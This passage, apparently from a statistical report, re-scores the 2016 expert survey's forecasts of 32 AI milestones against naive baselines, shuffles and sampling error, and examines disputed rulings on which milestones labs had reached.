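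Straight-line interpolation makes the score worse, even though Levermore was right that rounding made the forecasts look too cautious. The rounded probabilities add up to only 6.8 milestones, which equals the sum of squared errors by coincidence. The interpolated probabilities add up to 9.2, much closer to the 10 milestones that labs reached and to Levermore's own estimate by eye.

Moving from rounded to straight-line probabilities cuts the total squared error by 0.93 on the ten milestones that labs reached, but more than offsets this by adding 1.05 on the other 22. Angry Birds, which goes from 50% to 80%, adds the most error. Telephone banking, the history essay and translation all go from 10% to between 35% and 43%. Levermore judged that labs had reached none of these four. By contrast, four of the six surprises go only from 10% to 14%.

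Within the group of 24, the straight-line probabilities average 16.7% for the six milestones that labs reached and 17.2% for the 18 they didn't. Rounding removed the researchers' finer distinctions among these milestones, but those distinctions didn't help predict which ones labs would reach, at least on Levermore's rulings.

The log score gives him more support. It is 0.646 for the rounded forecasts and 0.626 for the straight-line ones (both by this report's calculation), so here rounding worsens the researchers' score by about 3%. For a milestone that labs reached, even moving the forecast from 10% to 14% cuts the log penalty from 2.30 to 1.97. With either method, the researchers do modestly better than the 0.693 for always saying 50%.

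The ruling on whether a single milestone was met affects the score much more than any of these differences. Checking whether AI could transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical human is therefore more useful than choosing between curves.

### Text came early, games and robots late

About nine milestones were expected and ten were reached, but these totals combine errors in opposite directions. Levermore's impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. He gave no figures for this, but they can be calculated from the straight-line probabilities. The grouping below is this report's own, and a few milestones could fit in other groups.

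| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected by 5.5 years | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing and explaining | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Python code and sorting | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Speech, images and video | 5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Music, mathematics, physics and telephone banking | 6 | 0.9 | 0 |

The pattern he saw does appear, most clearly in games. The researchers expected AI to reach about three of the seven game milestones, and it reached one, poker. In robotics, AI fell short by less than one milestone, which is very weak evidence. In text and code combined, the researchers expected AI to reach 2.2 milestones, and it reached 6.

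Some of the shortfall in games may come from Levermore's reliance on public demonstrations, since labs that have turned to language models have little reason to publish a system that plays Angry Birds at champion level. In 2016 labs often used games to show progress in AI, and respondents may have assumed that this work would continue. The surplus in text and code is harder to dismiss because those abilities have been publicly demonstrated.

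The errors in opposite directions help explain why the forecasts look well calibrated overall but do poorly at distinguishing the milestones that were met from those that weren't. The researchers predicted roughly the right number of milestones, but in the wrong subjects. Someone using the survey in 2016 to decide which AI abilities to prepare for first would have chosen game playing.

Levermore's ten successes were also bunched in time. Alexander checked the same list in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found the researchers too early on six milestones and too late on six. He dates six of Levermore's ten to 2022 and credits five milestones to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, about three months before Levermore's check.

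According to Alexander's dates, labs had reached only four of the ten milestones by the end of 2021. Scoring the same answers then, with the same rounding and year's allowance, would have given 0.08 by this report's calculation. Most of that improvement would have come from how little had happened, because a long list of 10% forecasts scores well when labs have reached only four of 32 milestones. The researchers would have looked like excellent forecasters then and much more ordinary ones a year later, when labs had reached six more milestones, including four that the researchers had given a rounded 10% chance.

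Levermore also moved all the forecasts earlier or later, and shuffled them between milestones, and every altered version scored worse. He took this as a sign that the researchers were about right on the overall pace up to 2023. That accuracy doesn't seem to have lasted. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 were too slow.

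## Did the researchers beat a naive baseline, or could it be luck?

The researchers' Brier score of 0.2125 beats the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. It is about the same as the score they would have got by giving every milestone the same well-chosen probability. 32 milestones are too few to tell whether either difference is more than luck.

A naive baseline is a forecast that follows a simple rule and uses no knowledge of the individual milestones. The skill score measures how much better a forecaster does than the baseline:

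$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier score of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0. The measure comes from meteorology. According to *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, a weather forecast may be accurate simply because the weather was easy to predict, and the skill score is meant to correct for that.

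### One probability for every milestone

The simplest baselines give all 32 milestones the same probability. Someone in 2016 could have used three of the four below. The fourth relies on hindsight because it uses the number of milestones labs reached. The figures are this report's calculations from Levermore's table.

| Baseline | Usable in 2016? | Brier score | Researchers' skill against it | Log score |
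|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | Yes | 0.260 | 18% | 0.792 |
| Always 50% | Yes | 0.250 | 15% | 0.693 |
| The researchers' own average, 21% | Yes, after the survey | 0.225 | 5% | 0.648 |
| The share that labs reached, 31% | No | 0.215 | 1% | 0.621 |

A forecast of 10% for every milestone is roughly what a sceptic might have given. It scores very well on the 22 milestones that labs missed and badly on the ten they reached.

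The third baseline, the pooled one, assigns every milestone the average of the researchers' 32 rounded probabilities. This keeps their view of how fast AI would progress overall but discards their beliefs about which milestones would come first. If their knowledge of the individual milestones was useful, the researchers should have beaten this baseline by a wide margin, but they beat it by only 0.012.

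That small lead depends on Levermore's rounding. With straight-line interpolation, the researchers' average forecast rises to 29%. The pooled baseline then scores 0.2155, slightly better than the researchers' 0.2163, so distinguishing between milestones did not improve their score. Someone in 2016 who gave every milestone the same chance of being met within five or six years, anywhere between 28% and 35%, would have scored slightly better than the researchers' interpolated forecasts.

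The log score gives much the same result. The researchers' rounded forecasts score 0.646, slightly better than the pooled baseline's 0.648 but worse than the hindsight share's 0.621. Their interpolated forecasts score 0.626, slightly worse than the matching pooled baseline's 0.623.

The 1% skill against the hindsight share is too small to interpret, because skill scores are biased in small samples. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) shows this with an example in which two systems predict a quantity with equal accuracy on average. The expected skill of one against the other should be zero, but it is $1-N/(N-2)$, or −6.7% with 32 forecasts. The bias for Brier scores will be different. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias.

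### What the researchers gained by telling milestones apart

Whenever a forecaster departs from the average, she takes a risk. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, writes the Brier score in a way that separates the cost of the risk from the reward. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability and $\varepsilon_i=p_i-\bar p$ the amount by which the forecast for milestone $i$ departs from it. Then

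$$\text{Brier}=\text{Brier}_{\text{pooled}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(o_i-\bar p)$$

MacKay compares the middle term to a stake and the last to a payoff. The forecaster pays the stake whatever happens, and gets a payoff only if the departures tend to point the right way. By this report's calculation:

| Forecasts | Pooled baseline | Stake | Payoff | Researchers' score |
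|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | 0.2248 | 0.0423 | 0.0547 | 0.2125 |
| Straight line | 0.2155 | 0.0520 | 0.0512 | 0.2163 |

(The first row is out by 0.0001 because of rounding.)

The payoff is positive in both rows, so the researchers did know something about which milestones would come first, but their forecasts were too far from the average. If each interpolated forecast had been halfway closer to the average, the Brier score would have been 0.203, clearly better than the pooled baseline. This helps explain what went wrong, but the researchers couldn't have been expected to get that score, because nobody could have known in 2016 that halfway was about right.

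### What does random guessing score?

Levermore's post also appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter there wrote that random predictions score 0.25, whether made by putting 50% on everything or by choosing between 0% and 100% with a coin flip. If so, the researchers did only a little better than random.

Levermore's reply, on the page that Rethink Priorities posted, was that these are different baselines with different scores:

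| Way of guessing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| A random probability between 0% and 100% | 0.33 |
| 10%, 50% or 90% at random | 0.36 |
| 0% or 100% by coin flip | 0.50 |

He argued that 0.36 was the right comparison, because 10%, 50% and 90% were the probabilities in the question. The commenter accepted the correction.

Levermore's arithmetic was right, but 0.36 is a very easy score to beat. The survey respondents weren't choosing among three probabilities at random, and nobody would rely on a forecaster who did. The commenter's 0.25 is a harder and more useful baseline, though it isn't the score for random guessing in the usual sense.

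The disagreement was bound to arise, because no proper scoring rule that averages over separate forecasts can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves this result. For the Brier score, it follows from the formula used to show that the score is proper. If a share $\pi$ of events happen, someone who always forecasts a probability of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-\pi)^2+\pi(1-\pi)$. This depends on $p$, even though no constant forecast shows any skill at telling events apart. No single score therefore marks where skill begins, and a forecaster can have positive skill against one unskilled baseline and negative skill against another.

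They suggest that the most rational approach is to ask whether a forecaster beats the best unskilled forecast. By the formula, that forecast is the constant $p=\pi$, which here is the hindsight share and scores 0.215. The researchers narrowly beat it with rounding and narrowly lose to it with interpolation. This is a harsh test, since nobody knew the share in 2016. It is also technically flawed, because a skill score that uses the share from the same events isn't proper except in very large samples. That matters when forecasters have a reason to game the score, but the survey respondents had none.

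### Later, sooner and shuffled

Levermore made some baselines by moving all the forecast dates later or sooner by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, and scored each one. The order of the milestones stays the same, so this tests whether the researchers had the overall pace right.

Levermore's page on the AI Impacts site gives two scores for the version with dates 1.5 times later, 0.26 in the summary and 0.27 further down. The discrepancy probably began in the post as he first published it, where the summary gave 0.26 for later and 0.27 for sooner, but the list below swapped them. The EA Forum copy gives 0.26 in both places.

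There is a larger problem, which is that his published scores for the shifted versions don't follow from the rounding rule he describes. The table sets them beside this report's recalculation with that rule and with straight lines. (The straight lines again stop at 90%.)

| Version | Levermore's figure | His rule, recalculated | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.2425 | 0.2314 |
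| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.2325 | 0.2185 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.2125 | 0.2163 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.2300 | 0.2222 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.2525 | 0.2459 |

It is unclear where Levermore's figures came from. His conclusion still holds, because the original dates score best in every column, but the differences are much smaller than he reported. With straight lines, making every date 20% later worsens the score by only 0.002, so the scores are weak evidence for the researchers' timelines over somewhat slower ones. Levermore thought the comparison should move readers slightly away from timelines more than 1.5 times longer or shorter than the researchers'. That seems right, though even a slight shift may be too much.

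He also shuffled the forecasts, giving each milestone the dates the researchers had given another. This keeps their overall optimism and spread of probabilities but removes any knowledge they had about individual milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest.

That was a single, unlucky shuffle. The average score over all possible shuffles is 0.267 by this report's calculation, and only about one shuffle in six scores as badly as his. The average can be calculated without shuffling, because shuffling leaves the stake from the previous table unchanged and makes the payoff zero on average. The expected score is therefore 0.2248 + 0.0423.

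Comparing the real order with every possible shuffle is called a permutation test. If the researchers had no idea which milestones would come first, their score should be typical of the shuffled scores. Those scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.034. The researchers' score of 0.2125 is about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average, and 11.5% of shuffles do as well or better. Statisticians usually require less than 5% before they call a result significant.

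Much of even this advantage comes from the World Series of Poker milestone. Without that milestone, 32% of shuffles match or beat the researchers. With straight lines and all 32 milestones, the real order beats the average shuffle by only 1.3 standard deviations.

The shuffle is also easier to beat than the pooled baseline. It randomly assigns milestones very different probabilities, such as 10% and 90%, which tends to worsen the Brier score. Someone with no idea which milestones will come first should give them all the same probability.

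### Baselines that would need more data

All of these baselines come from the survey or from the outcomes. A better one would use what anyone could have observed about AI before 2016.

A constant-hazard baseline assumes that every milestone labs haven't yet reached has the same chance of falling in each short stretch of time. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the probability that labs reach a milestone within $t$ years is

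$$P(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is hard to estimate. Ideally, someone would take a list of unsolved tasks that researchers drew up in, say, 2006 and count how many of them labs had solved by 2016. The tasks would have to be about as hard as the survey's and include the ones everyone later forgot about, because a list of famous successes would make the rate far too high.

A commenter on the EA Forum suggested using the formula to work backwards from the ten-year probabilities in the fixed-years framing. The median answers there average 40%, which implies a rate of about 5.2% a year and a 25% chance by 5.5 years. Giving every milestone a 25% chance scores 0.219 by this report's calculation, between the researchers' score and the pooled baseline for rounded forecasts. This isn't really a naive forecast, because the rate comes from other researchers in the same survey.

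At a single horizon, a constant-hazard baseline with one rate for all milestones is equivalent to giving every milestone the same probability. A rate between about 6% and 8% a year would have beaten the interpolated forecasts. The baseline is more useful with several horizons to score, because one rate has to fit all of them.

Trend extrapolation is more demanding. For each milestone, it needs a record of measured progress before the survey, a level on the same scale that counts as success, and an estimate of how far such trends usually deviate from the extrapolated line. Speech recognition had published error rates and Atari had game scores, so an analyst could have extended the trend and estimated the probability that it would reach the human level by a given date. There is no obvious measure to plot for a Top 40 song or a history essay.

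There is a little evidence that the effort would be worthwhile. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own one-year predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22. His predictions were most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. They were worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a subfield was fashionable. In the earlier post containing those predictions, he had argued from his record of forecasts about Atari that more work on measuring and extrapolating AI progress might be very valuable. His 0.22 can't be compared directly with the researchers' 0.21, because the questions were different.

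Extrapolation would probably have helped most with the 2016 milestones for which researchers already had benchmarks, such as transcription. It seems less likely to have predicted the Python milestone, because there had been little progress in writing code from a description.

### How much of the score is luck?

Suppose the 32 milestones are a sample from a much larger pool of tasks that the survey could have asked about. A different sample would have given a different Brier score, and the standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for tests of language models, and the arithmetic is the same here. With $s_i$ for the squared error on milestone $i$ and $\bar s$ for the average,

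$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

The standard error for the researchers' rounded forecasts is 0.054 by this report's calculation. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.32. That range includes the scores of all four constant baselines, all the shifted versions and the average shuffle.

But comparing an interval with a baseline in this way discards information. The researchers and the baseline were scored on the same milestones, so a surprise such as Python worsened both scores. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

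| Baseline | Researchers' lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Always 50% | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| The researchers' own average | 0.012 | 0.035 |

Pairing the scores by milestone cuts the standard error of the researchers' lead over the pooled baseline from 0.072 to 0.035. Pairing doesn't change the standard error of their lead over always saying 50%, because that baseline scores exactly 0.25 on every milestone. A lead normally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these leads is close to that size.

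MacKay gives a shortcut for estimating the uncertainty in the gap between two Brier scores without using outcomes. If two sets of forecasts typically differ by $\delta$ (the root-mean-square difference), the standard error of the gap is at most about $\delta/\sqrt N$. The interpolated forecasts and the version with dates 1.5 times sooner differ by about 20 percentage points, so the standard error is at most about 0.036. The gap between their scores was 0.030, so even the version that did worst in the straight-line column may have lost by bad luck.

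### Language models settled several milestones at once

These standard errors assume that the milestones are independent, but they aren't. Levermore counted the Python milestone as met because of OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained to write code. He counted the milestone about explaining moves in computer games after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him. The three question-answering milestones he counted also depend on much the same technology.

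If labs had missed both the question-answering and explaining milestones, the researchers' Brier score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.21, by this report's calculation. That difference is larger than the gap between the researchers' score and that of any constant baseline.

The effective sample size expresses this as a number. It is the number of independent milestones that would carry as much information as the correlated ones do. For $N$ milestones in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores within each group,

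$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Thirty-two milestones in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, would count as 20 independent milestones. They would count as 32 with no correlation and as 8 with perfect correlation.

Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect from the data. It adds up the errors within each group before squaring them, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test provided roughly as much information as a thousand independent questions.

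By this report's calculation, grouping the survey's milestones into the seven kinds used earlier (question answering, games, robotics and so on) raises the standard error of the Brier score from 0.054 to 0.074, with an effective sample size of about 17. Language models also met the Python milestone, so the text and code milestones could be treated as one group. That raises the standard error to 0.085 and lowers the effective sample size to about 13. The researchers beat always saying 50% by 0.038, which is less than half that standard error.

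Clustering by the same seven kinds cuts the standard error of the lead over the pooled baseline from 0.035 to 0.011, because the researchers' gains and losses against that baseline happen to cancel within most groups. The smaller figure isn't reliable, since clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only seven groups. Even if it were correct, the lead would be only slightly more than one standard error.

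### How many milestones would be enough?

Telling a good forecaster from a mediocre one takes more questions than most people expect. MacKay considers events that are all 50% likely and a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points on each, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On average, she scores 0.01 worse than someone who knows the true probabilities. She still has a 16% chance of scoring better after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400. By this report's calculation, her chance after 32 questions is about 30%.

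Simulations with more varied probabilities give similar results. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found that over 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points only about three-quarters of the time. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Metaculus Journal), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus added noise to perfect forecasts and checked whether a statistical test could detect it. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test detected it less than half the time. The simulated questions were independent, and correlated ones would make the noise even harder to detect, according to the article.

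Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, close to the 352 people who answered the 2016 survey. When the best contestants were almost perfect, the most likely winner was ranked about 100th in true accuracy. The top contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many weaker ones made errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, which is surely closer to how AI forecasting works. Still, the respondent with the best score in the survey data was probably lucky.

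Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a lead of size $d$:

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the question-by-question differences between the two sets of scores. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real lead and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Because $d$ is squared, halving the lead quadruples the number of questions. With the variances from the 2016 milestones, this report's calculation gives:

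| Lead to detect | Independent milestones needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0375, the researchers' lead over always saying 50% | about 530 |
| 0.02 over the pooled baseline, a skill of about 9% | about 750 |
| 0.012, their actual lead over the pooled baseline | about 2,000 |

These numbers are rough because the variances come from only 32 milestones. They are in line with earlier work on weather forecasting. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that weather forecasters need a few hundred forecasts to establish skill at predicting infrequent events. Weather forecasters can collect that many in a year or two, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts survey had 39 tasks.

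## What if people disagree about whether a milestone was reached?

The Brier score of 0.2125 that Levermore calculated for the researchers depends on 32 outcome rulings, and he and his readers disagreed about seven of them. For example, he ruled that AI could not yet write a good high-school history essay in early 2023. Reversing that one ruling raises the Brier score to about 0.24 and lowers the researchers' skill score against the hindsight share from about +1% to −5%.

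### A lab may never have tried Angry Birds

Levermore counted only milestones that labs had publicly achieved, not all those that were feasible, so his count of ten is probably too low. His 90% interval of 7 to 15 milestones extends further above ten than below it.

He thought AI had missed the Angry Birds milestone mostly because no lab had seriously tried. When a reader asked how many milestones labs could have reached with a year's effort, he named four candidates: Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' play, laundry, and Go with a human amount of practice. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he guessed there was a 40–50% chance that labs would have managed two of them, though he gave this guess little weight.

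An undercount can help or hurt a forecaster. If a judge changes a ruling from "not met" to "met", the squared error for a forecast of $p$ changes by

$$(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 50%, so undercounting makes low forecasts look better than they were and high ones look worse. Of the 22 milestones that Levermore ruled unmet, 18 have a rounded forecast of 10% and four have 50%, so his undercount can only have made the researchers' rounded score look better than it was. With straight-line probabilities, however, the forecast for Angry Birds is 80%, and counting it as feasible would improve the score from 0.216 to 0.198, by this report's calculation.

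Levermore's interval allows for a wide range of scores. If the true count was 7, the rounded forecasts could score anywhere from 0.14 to 0.24, depending on which three of his ten successes were wrong. If it was 15, they could score from 0.24 to 0.34. (These ranges are also this report's calculation, and their ends are unlikely, because they assume that all the errors fall on the most helpful or most harmful milestones.)

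Feasibility is hard to judge because it is conditional on a lab choosing to try. Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe the general problem in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). To check a conditional forecast, someone must first show that the condition held exactly as the forecaster intended. If it only roughly held, the forecaster can reply that nobody has tested the forecast. For Angry Birds, the condition doesn't seem to have held at all.

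### The rulings that readers challenged

Alexander was working on his own check when Levermore published, and he had judged five milestones differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher at AI Impacts, had doubts about two more.

For StarCraft, the survey required a system to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, working from a video of the screen. Levermore originally ruled that labs had reached this milestone. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, could beat 99.8% of human players and won more than half its games against professionals. Alexander objected that it hadn't beaten the champions, and Levermore later agreed that "the best" should mean the very best. AlphaStar had beaten the top player, Serral, two times out of three, but only when Serral played under heavy restrictions.

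Another reader thought either ruling was reasonable. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, because a computer that wins on speed is boring to watch, and without the limit it might have beaten anyone. AlphaStar also didn't work from the pixels on the screen, but a lab could probably have trained an image classifier to do that part. These are good reasons to think the milestone was feasible, although DeepMind hadn't reached it.

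Levermore also changed his mind about whether AI could explain its moves in computer games, this time from "not met" to "met". Alexander had played part of a game of chess with ChatGPT, which explained all its moves until it began making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with it and thought its explanations were good. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, play *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds, and it clearly explained what Agent57 was supposedly doing.

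An account of an imaginary game is weak evidence for a milestone that covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine", because it doesn't explain any machine's actual moves. But AI Impacts asked only for an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and a plausible but false one might meet that standard. Levermore described himself as "just about convinced".

The two changes left his count at ten but raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft ruling had no effect on the score, because the rounded forecast was 50%. The whole increase came from the milestone about explaining moves, which had a forecast of 10%.

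### What does "given only" allow?

Stein-Perlman's two objections were about sorting and Python. He thought the survey had specified how a system must do these tasks and that existing systems did them differently.

The sorting milestone requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than those in its training data, "without being given the form of the solution". Stein-Perlman felt strongly that language models didn't qualify. Levermore had instead relied on a learned sorting algorithm that its developers had tested on up to a billion numbers. It was on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ sorting routine. Stein-Perlman deferred to him, but Levermore noted that nobody had tried to find holes in his reasoning. It does seem to have one, because a fast system didn't necessarily work out how to sort. Its designers could have built in the form of the solution.

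In the survey's Python milestone, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI had trained Codex on open-source code, which includes many quicksort programs. Levermore was open to being wrong, but he thought "given" referred to what the system receives when someone uses it, and that the organisers would otherwise have written "trained only on". He compared this with the StarCraft milestone, where a system "given a video of the screen" could presumably have trained on other things.

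The wording of other milestones supports both readings. The Go milestone limits the system's practice with the words "training only on", which supports Levermore's reading. But in the milestone on translating speech from subtitled films, "given only" plainly refers to the films the system learns from. The quicksort examples also suggest that the organisers meant a system that works out the algorithm itself, since one that already knows quicksort wouldn't need them. That makes Python one of the more doubtful of Levermore's ten successes.

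### Typical humans, bilingual friends and history teachers

Alexander initially ruled the transcription milestone unmet because he remembered it as requiring AI to match the best human transcribers. The survey's wording is "a typical human", and he withdrew the objection. Levermore's evidence was OpenAI's report that its Whisper system came close to professional transcribers, which suggested it was better than most people.

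But the milestone also specifies a variety of accents and a noisy environment. Another reader judged that Whisper probably beat a typical person on clear speech in standard accents, but did worse on a noisy sample. One sample is weak evidence. A system that falls slightly short might also still meet the survey's test if a lab could close the gap within a year.

The evidence on translation was no better. Alexander counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they could translate web pages better than AI. He himself called this "questionable anecdata". Alexander eventually accepted all of Levermore's rulings but remained least sure of this one.

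The history essay had to earn "high grades". Levermore ruled this milestone unmet because he thought that if ChatGPT had written such an essay, someone would have said so publicly. One high-school teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader asked ChatGPT the survey's example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the essay 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for a British student aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

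Alexander then pointed to essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed they were good enough. But Levermore kept his ruling because he considered Bing's release too late for his February 2023 cutoff, though he said OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before then. He later said much the same about GPT-4.

The survey's definition depends on what a lab could do, so a model counts even if the lab that built it has not released it. The essay milestone should therefore count as met. That gives 11 successes and a Brier score of 0.2375, which Levermore reported as 0.24.

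The table shows this report's calculation of how reversing each of the seven rulings on its own would change his final score of 0.2125 (a skill of +1%).

| Milestone | Rounded forecast | Levermore's final ruling | Brier score after reversal | Skill against the hindsight share after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 50% | Not met | 0.2125 | +6% |
| Sorting | 50% | Met | 0.2125 | −5% |
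| Python | 10% | Met | 0.1875 | +7% |
| Transcription | 10% | Met | 0.1875 | +7% |
| Explaining moves | 10% | Met | 0.1875 | +7% |
| Translation | 10% | Not met | 0.2375 | −5% |
| History essay | 10% | Not met | 0.2375 | −5% |

The StarCraft and sorting rulings change the skill score but not the Brier score, because they change the share of milestones met and therefore the baseline.

### Can we just leave out the unclear milestones?

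Leaving out all seven greatly improves the researchers' Brier score, to 0.154 on the remaining 25 milestones by this report's calculation. Their skill against the hindsight share rises to 16%.

This improvement is misleading. People argue about a milestone when AI is close to reaching it (nobody argued in 2023 about whether AI could write a bestseller), so leaving out the close cases removes the milestones where AI had recently come a long way. Five of the seven involve text, code or speech, the areas where progress had most surprised the researchers, and three of them are among the six surprises that made up most of the original score. A scorer could fairly drop a question whose wording was hopeless from the start, but should decide that before looking at the outcomes and forecasts.

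A panel of judges is a better remedy. In 2023, Levermore's original rulings gave a score of 0.1875. Alexander's would have given 0.2375 by this report's calculation, assuming he agreed with Levermore about the other 27 milestones. Depending on which of these two careful people judged, the researchers could have scored either much better or barely better than someone who always said 50%.

Several judges would average out personal quirks and mistakes such as Alexander's memory of the transcription question. They shouldn't see the forecasts, and they should rule separately before they talk. The discussion in 2023 quickly brought the two men close to agreement, and their final rulings don't show how far apart they started. A panel can't fix ambiguous wording, though. If "given only" has two reasonable readings, adding judges will mostly show how popular each reading is.

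The scorer can also report bounds on the Brier score. In the best case for the researchers, labs had met none of the five disputed milestones with a 10% forecast, and the score is 0.1375. In the worst case, labs had met all five, and the score is 0.2625. The StarCraft and sorting rulings don't affect either bound. The range includes 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so someone who accepts any combination of these rulings can't be sure that the researchers did better than that. Reporting bounds is honest but crude, since it gives a far-fetched combination of rulings as much prominence as a likely one.

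### Giving a ruling a probability

Judges don't have to choose between "met" and "not met". A judge who thinks there is a 70% chance that labs had met a milestone can say so. Write $q$ for the judge's probability and $p$ for the researcher's forecast. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-q$, so the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

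The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, but $q$ is now the judge's belief about the outcome instead of the forecaster's belief about the future.

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the judge's probability, $q$. The second comes from the judge's doubt, so the forecaster can't reduce it. It is zero when the judge is certain and has a maximum of 0.25 when $q$ is 50%. Even a researcher who gave exactly the judge's probability would expect to score $q(1-q)$, because a definite ruling would eventually be 1 or 0 and her forecast would miss it.

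A scorer who leaves out the second term will make unclear milestones look like successes for the forecaster. Suppose a judge gives each of the seven disputed milestones a 50% chance of having been met and accepts the other 25 rulings. By this report's calculation, the researchers' expected score is 0.200. Without the second term it would be 0.145, a difference due entirely to the judge's uncertainty. But when the scorer compares two forecasters on the same milestones, the term is the same for both and cancels out.

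The score that definite rulings would give could also differ from the expected 0.200, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 if the rulings are independent. Raising the essay's probability from 50% to 90%, which seems reasonable after the Bing evidence, increases the expected score to 0.210.

This method works well for Angry Birds, where the judge doesn't know whether a lab could have succeeded and can estimate the chance. It is less natural for StarCraft, where judges could know everything about AlphaStar's games and still disagree about who "the best human players" are, because no further fact would settle the question. In such cases, $q$ is better understood as the share of reasonable judges who would rule that the milestone was met.

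### "I was almost right"

Tetlock studied what happens when a scorer takes forecasters' views about unclear outcomes into account. *Expert Political Judgment* (2006) describes his almost 20-year study of how well experts predict political events. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes scored better than the hedgehogs, who complained about the scoring.

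Tetlock adjusted the scores to test whether the complaints were valid. One adjustment accounted for disputes over whether events had confirmed or refuted a forecast. It didn't help the hedgehogs catch up, because both groups raised such disputes about equally often, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also called *Expert Political Judgment*. Another adjustment gave partial credit for forecasts that the experts considered near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large amounts of credit closed the gap.

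The objection to this kind of credit is that forecasters can use it to explain away almost any failure. The experts also said that they had been right but too early, that an unlikely shock had intervened, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often called their own wrong forecasts near misses, but almost none of them made the same excuse for a rival.

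This fits an earlier paper by Tetlock and colleagues (1998), subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". They found that experts on world politics tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their preferred account of the past. The tendency was strongest among experts who most wanted simplicity and definite answers.

Some near misses do deserve credit, as the StarCraft case shows, but the credit should change the outcome used to score everyone, not just the score of the person who asks for it. Suppose labs narrowly missed a milestone that an optimist had given a 90% chance and a sceptic 10%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If a judge treats the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the squared gaps become 0.36 for the optimist and 0.04 for the sceptic. The optimist still does much worse, but the sceptic's score also gets worse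 because 10% was too dismissive.

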